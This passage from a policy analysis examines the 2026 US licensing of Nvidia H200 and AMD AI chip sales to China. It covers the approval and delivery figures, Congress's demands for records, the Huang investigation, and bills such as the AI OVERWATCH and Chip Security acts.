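A more practical weakness of the market argument is that it depends on Beijing's cooperation. In July 2026 China was preparing to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A government that rations American chips to protect its own manufacturers is unlikely to let its developers become dependent on those chips. By August, James reported, Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market.

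Supporters of the sales had a separate answer to the smuggling cases. Smugglers sell to anyone who pays, whereas Trump had limited the H200 to "approved customers", and Nvidia stressed that the Commerce Department would vet them. The difference matters because the American government at least knows who a licensed buyer is and can attach conditions to the sale. But the chip is equally useful to an army either way, so the strength of this answer depends on how well the department vets buyers.

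### What the government approved

Outsiders could not judge the vetting for most of 2026. Warren and Meeks reviewed the first H200 licence in March and warned that it risked harming national security, but disclosure rules kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). The licence records that Mast published on November 19 included many of those details.

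BIS approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that companies had asked to sell, under 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The figures cover both the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia had asked in a single application to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. BIS approved a total of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

Three other approved buyers were on the Chinese military companies list when Mast published the records: Alibaba (75,000 chips), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Together with Tencent, they were approved for 272,000 chips, or 30.9 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such firms, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is right for approvals, but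 the records do not establish how many chips were sent.

The share of approved chips going to companies on the Pentagon's list also depends on the date used. The Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so at least 17 percent of the approved chips were for a company already on it. Tencent runs games, a messaging service and a cloud business, and its listing does not show that it would use these chips for military work, but it is reasonable to ask what BIS did to rule that out.

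Other details in the records are more troubling for the defence based on vetting. Every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", Inquisitr reported. Yet several of Nvidia's named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that Mast called fake companies and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found their offices empty. Mast said it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them, but his remark does not establish whether it did. If it did, the distinction between smuggled and licensed chips is much less clear than the administration suggested.

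Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, also doubted that officials were approving everything "willy nilly", since they had approved only about one chip in four. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because a company that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs.

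### What reached China

The licence records end on May 11, 2026, and list permissions rather than deliveries. Quaggin reported that in mid-July Kessler was still calling the quantity delivered "trivial".

Deliveries picked up over the summer. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Reuters later reported that several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Washington had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, and regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. Keeping the chips off the mainland protects Chinese chipmakers' sales at home, but it does little to limit what Chinese AI developers gain, because engineers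 in Beijing can use a Hong Kong data centre remotely.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a larger number. Betz reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Few of these can have been H20s, because Teter testified that Nvidia had shipped hardly any. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, the revenue corresponds to roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. This estimate may include chips sent to Hong Kong. Even so, "trivial" was a fair description in July but probably not by the end of October.

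Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" beside the size of the market. That is about right for Nvidia's shareholders, since the licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Comparing the shipments with what China could make itself is a better test of the senators' claim. By the table's figures, 80,000 to 96,000 H200s can do more than half as many calculations per second as the 200,000 chips Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025. Huawei has presumably increased its output since then, so the H200s' share of China's supply in 2026 would be smaller. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything BIS approved, the total would have been nearly six times Huawei's expected output for 2025.

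Smuggling further complicates the comparison. The Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to the letter from Representative Amo's office. The top of that range is well above the number of chips delivered under license in 2026.

The senators' warning about a large transfer of computing power fits what Washington approved much better than what China received. China has received far less than the American licences allowed, mostly because Beijing limited imports and Nvidia has now chosen to halt its licensed shipments.

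## Demands for records and bills to stop the sales

Democrats tried to stop the sales in two ways. They demanded licence records, which the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) entitled them to see. They also backed bills, which required Republican partners, and they usually found them.

### The licence records

On December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump approved the H200, Meeks and Warren asked Kessler for the information behind the decision. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they relied on the ECRA provision that covers licence applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence. They set a deadline of January 12, 2026, and wanted Kessler to brief their committees before he approved any H200 licence. They also complained of a pattern, writing that a month earlier Kessler had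 approved about $1 billion worth of advanced AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, despite those countries' close relationships with China.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department met the deadline. BIS issued its rule easing H200 licensing the day after the deadline. By March, Warren and Meeks had reviewed the first H200 licence, so they had at least part of what they wanted. ECRA allowed them to read the file but gave them no power to delay the licence.

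The two Democrats could not publish the data either. ECRA forbids members to disclose confidential licensing information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest, and a minority lacks the votes to make that decision. The two Democrats could therefore give only a general warning in March, and the data became public only when Mast, who led the majority on his committee, released it on November 19.

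Mast had his own reasons to release the records, since doing so helped both his investigation and his bill to limit the sales. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, the former State Department lawyer Khawam (2026) quotes a January post in which Mast accused Huang of wanting to supply millions of AI chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The records named both firms as approved buyers. Mast published them a week after Huang's resignation, while he was seeking Kessler's testimony.

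Warren invoked the ECRA provision again on July 23, 2026, over a gap in the rules for chip factories. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explains that Huawei once used a shell company to order possibly millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025, BIS told such manufacturers to presume that any advanced chip they exported needed a licence unless they had made certain checks.

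That rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement in another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and stop enforcing it, and more than a year later it had not issued a replacement. Warren argued that TSMC could therefore once again make chips for unvetted middlemen in third countries. If she was right, China could get advanced chips this way even if H200 sales were banned.

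### The Huang investigation

On November 11, Warren and Coons wrote to Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff, about Nvidia's contacts with the government. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released, cited New York Times reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang through an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024. Huang had acknowledged a close personal relationship with the executive.

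The letter also cited reports in the Times and Bloomberg that Nvidia had intervened in a Commerce Department investigation into suspected chip smuggling by Megaspeed. The department reportedly transferred the case to the Justice Department, and the investigation later changed course.

Warren and Coons asked the three officials to preserve all related records, to confirm by November 17 that they had given the necessary orders, and to brief members of Congress. They named some of the records they had in mind:

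- a memorandum on the suspected operation that senior officials reportedly saw before Trump's trip to China in May 2026
- correspondence from August 2025 between Teter and Kessler about Megaspeed
- documents on Huang's meetings with senior officials about export controls and the revenue share.

A request to preserve records puts officials on notice, which makes it harder for them to explain a missing file if a committee with subpoena power later asks for it. The request does not oblige anyone to hand the records over.

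Huang resigned the next day. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, supported an investigation of Huang's potential influence on chip policy. Schumer asked what Trump had known when he invited Huang aboard Air Force One for the May trip. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, called for a classified briefing and said Meeks and Jim Himes, the ranking member of the Intelligence Committee, would lead House Democrats' efforts.

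The reports concerned a Singapore company and suspected smuggling, and did not show anything wrong with the licensed H200 sales. A Chinese operation against Huang would not disprove his argument that China's developers should depend on American chips, but he had been the best-known advocate of that argument and had made it to Trump in person. Moolenaar called him "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

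Republicans could also compel testimony. Moolenaar said the House committees would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date, and within three weeks both Huang and Teter had given interviews. They gave much fuller accounts of the revenue share than Democrats had obtained through their 2025 letters.

In mid-November the Commerce Department also issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

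### How the bills would work

Members of both parties had been writing bills since 2025. Some of the bills would have stopped H200 sales, while others would have slowed them or attached conditions.

| Bill | H200 | Blackwell-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | American customers come first | American customers come first |
| SAFE Chips Act, December 2025 | BIS must deny licences for 30 months | BIS must deny licences for 30 months |
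| Meeks's bill, December 2025 | Sales blocked | Sales blocked |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House version, January 2026 | 30 days' notice, during which Congress can vote to block a sale | BIS must deny licences, with no end date |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate version, April 2026 | 30 days' notice, with detailed certifications | BIS must deny licences, with no end date |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, defence-bill version, as reported in December 2026 | Case-by-case licences, with 30 days for Congress to block a sale | Sales banned for at least 18 months |
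| Chip Security Act, 2026 | Sales allowed, with location tracking | No separate ban |

The GAIN AI Act, which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced and Warren backed, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. In October 2025 the Senate passed it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of support for the chip provision, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill and it was in a package of noncontroversial amendments.

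MeriTalk reported that the final agreement between the two chambers left the provision out. Khawam writes that negotiators dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The January 2026 rule kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can withdraw that rule without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Coons led the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required BIS for 30 months to deny licences for chips more advanced than those China could already buy. At the time, that covered any chip better than the H20. The Lobby News' *S. 3374* dates the bill's introduction to December 4, 2025, four days before Trump approved the H200, and lists no action beyond its referral to the Senate Banking Committee.

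Meeks introduced his own bill on December 18 with a group of House Democrats. Roy and Borter (2025) report in *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* that it would block sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200. A bill from Democrats alone had little chance of a vote in a Republican House.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act the next day. His draft applied to any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present.

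The revised bill divides chips into "covered" and "restricted" categories. The Commerce Department must notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip, or 60 days around the summer recess. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The department must refuse licences for restricted chips, and the president cannot waive this requirement.

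The Senate version, which Banks, Warren, Shaheen and three other senators introduced on April 30, contains the same two categories. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more and restricts those at 21,000 or more. The H200 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 and is covered. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under another threshold, 2,400, but its fast memory may still mean the bill covers it.

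The upper limit of 21,000 is the one BIS chose in January, so the bill's sponsors had accepted the administration's dividing line between chips it might license and chips it would not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the restricted category as a way to "codify President Trump's prohibition" on Blackwell-class exports. Both versions also restrict weaker chips first sold after January 1, 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the threshold.

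The bill would still have interrupted H200 sales. Both versions cancel existing licences for covered chips to China and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". How long the freeze lasted would depend on how quickly officials wrote the document. The Senate version would also require them to judge whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, the central claim in Nvidia's case for selling.

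The Senate version omitted the House's procedure for blocking a sale but required far more of BIS before it could approve one. The bureau would have to certify that the government had no information indicating that a buyer had ever supported China's military, even indirectly. This requirement could have stopped more sales than a vote in Congress. BIS could hardly have certified this for Tencent, for example, while the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company.

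The Chip Security Act, led in the Senate by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, targets smuggling. It would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report any that had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, Roll Call reported. The legislation could make smuggling easier to detect, but it would not stop a licensed buyer in China from using the chips. The MATCH Act, from Ricketts, Schumer and others, would press allied countries to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment.

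### The objections to the bills

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act because it limited the president. When a social media post called the bill an assault on presidential authority, he replied, "Correct." Opponents also argued that the bill unconstitutionally intruded on the president's power over foreign affairs.

Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that authority. In a 1998 defence law, for example, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter arms-export system. He is less comfortable with the flat ban on restricted chips. He argues that a ban can outlast the reasons for it, and that a notice-and-review system for every chip would adapt better.

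In the days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill. Some wrongly claimed that it would let Jeffries "greenlight" chip sales to China. The bill lets Congress block a licence but not grant one. The publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

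Industry groups objected most strongly to tracking. In September 2026, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They warned of "reinforcing the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". The commercial risk is real, because Beijing had already cited security concerns when it told companies to avoid the H20. The AI developer Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the bills.

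Nvidia's position on the GAIN AI Act appears to have shifted. At a Senate Banking hearing on December 3, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang said he did not recall the comment.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The NDAA was again the supporters' best chance of getting the bills into law. In July 2026, senators put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble for the floor. They had already weakened the AI OVERWATCH Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that the new version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

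Senator Jim Banks presented the result as support for Trump's policy. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) said the measure would write the January H200 rule's controls into law. Before licensing a less advanced chip, the Commerce Department would certify that the sale did not reduce American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. This test, as Banks summarised it, is weaker than the one in April's bill, and Tencent might pass it despite being on the Chinese military companies list.

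Democrats helped delay the export controls, which were part of the defence bill. On July 14 they voted against opening debate on it because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The bill was still stalled in September, when Schumer and Warren called for votes on export controls.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last important Republican holdout, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defence package, which they expected to release within days.

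As Faisal describes it, the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but not sales of the H200, which the US government would continue to license case by case. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for less advanced chips such as the H200. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

This is at best a partial victory for the Democrats who called the H200 a danger in December 2025. The Trump administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop Trump from offering those chips in trade talks, as he had done with the H20. If he signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire around June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.

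### What changes in January 2027

Control of Congress changes hands in January, as Mollenkamp noted, so Democrats will gain the majority powers they lacked in 2025 and 2026. If Meeks and Warren chair the committees where they are now ranking members, they could seek subpoenas for the records that Warren and Coons asked officials to preserve. A Democratic majority on either committee could also publish licence data, as Mast did.

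Some Republicans had already begun using these powers against the administration. A December 4 headline from Faisal's outlet reported a Senate vote to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China. The change of control may therefore affect hearings and records most if Republicans lose interest once the scandal fades.

Blocking an H200 licence would remain difficult even with a majority. Trump could veto a joint resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The AI OVERWATCH Act takes this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law but have never stopped a sale with one.

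Congress gets most of its influence over arms sales from an informal custom. The State Department shows planned sales to the relevant committees early and generally waits if a chair or ranking member objects. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the oversight. In February 2025, the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold.
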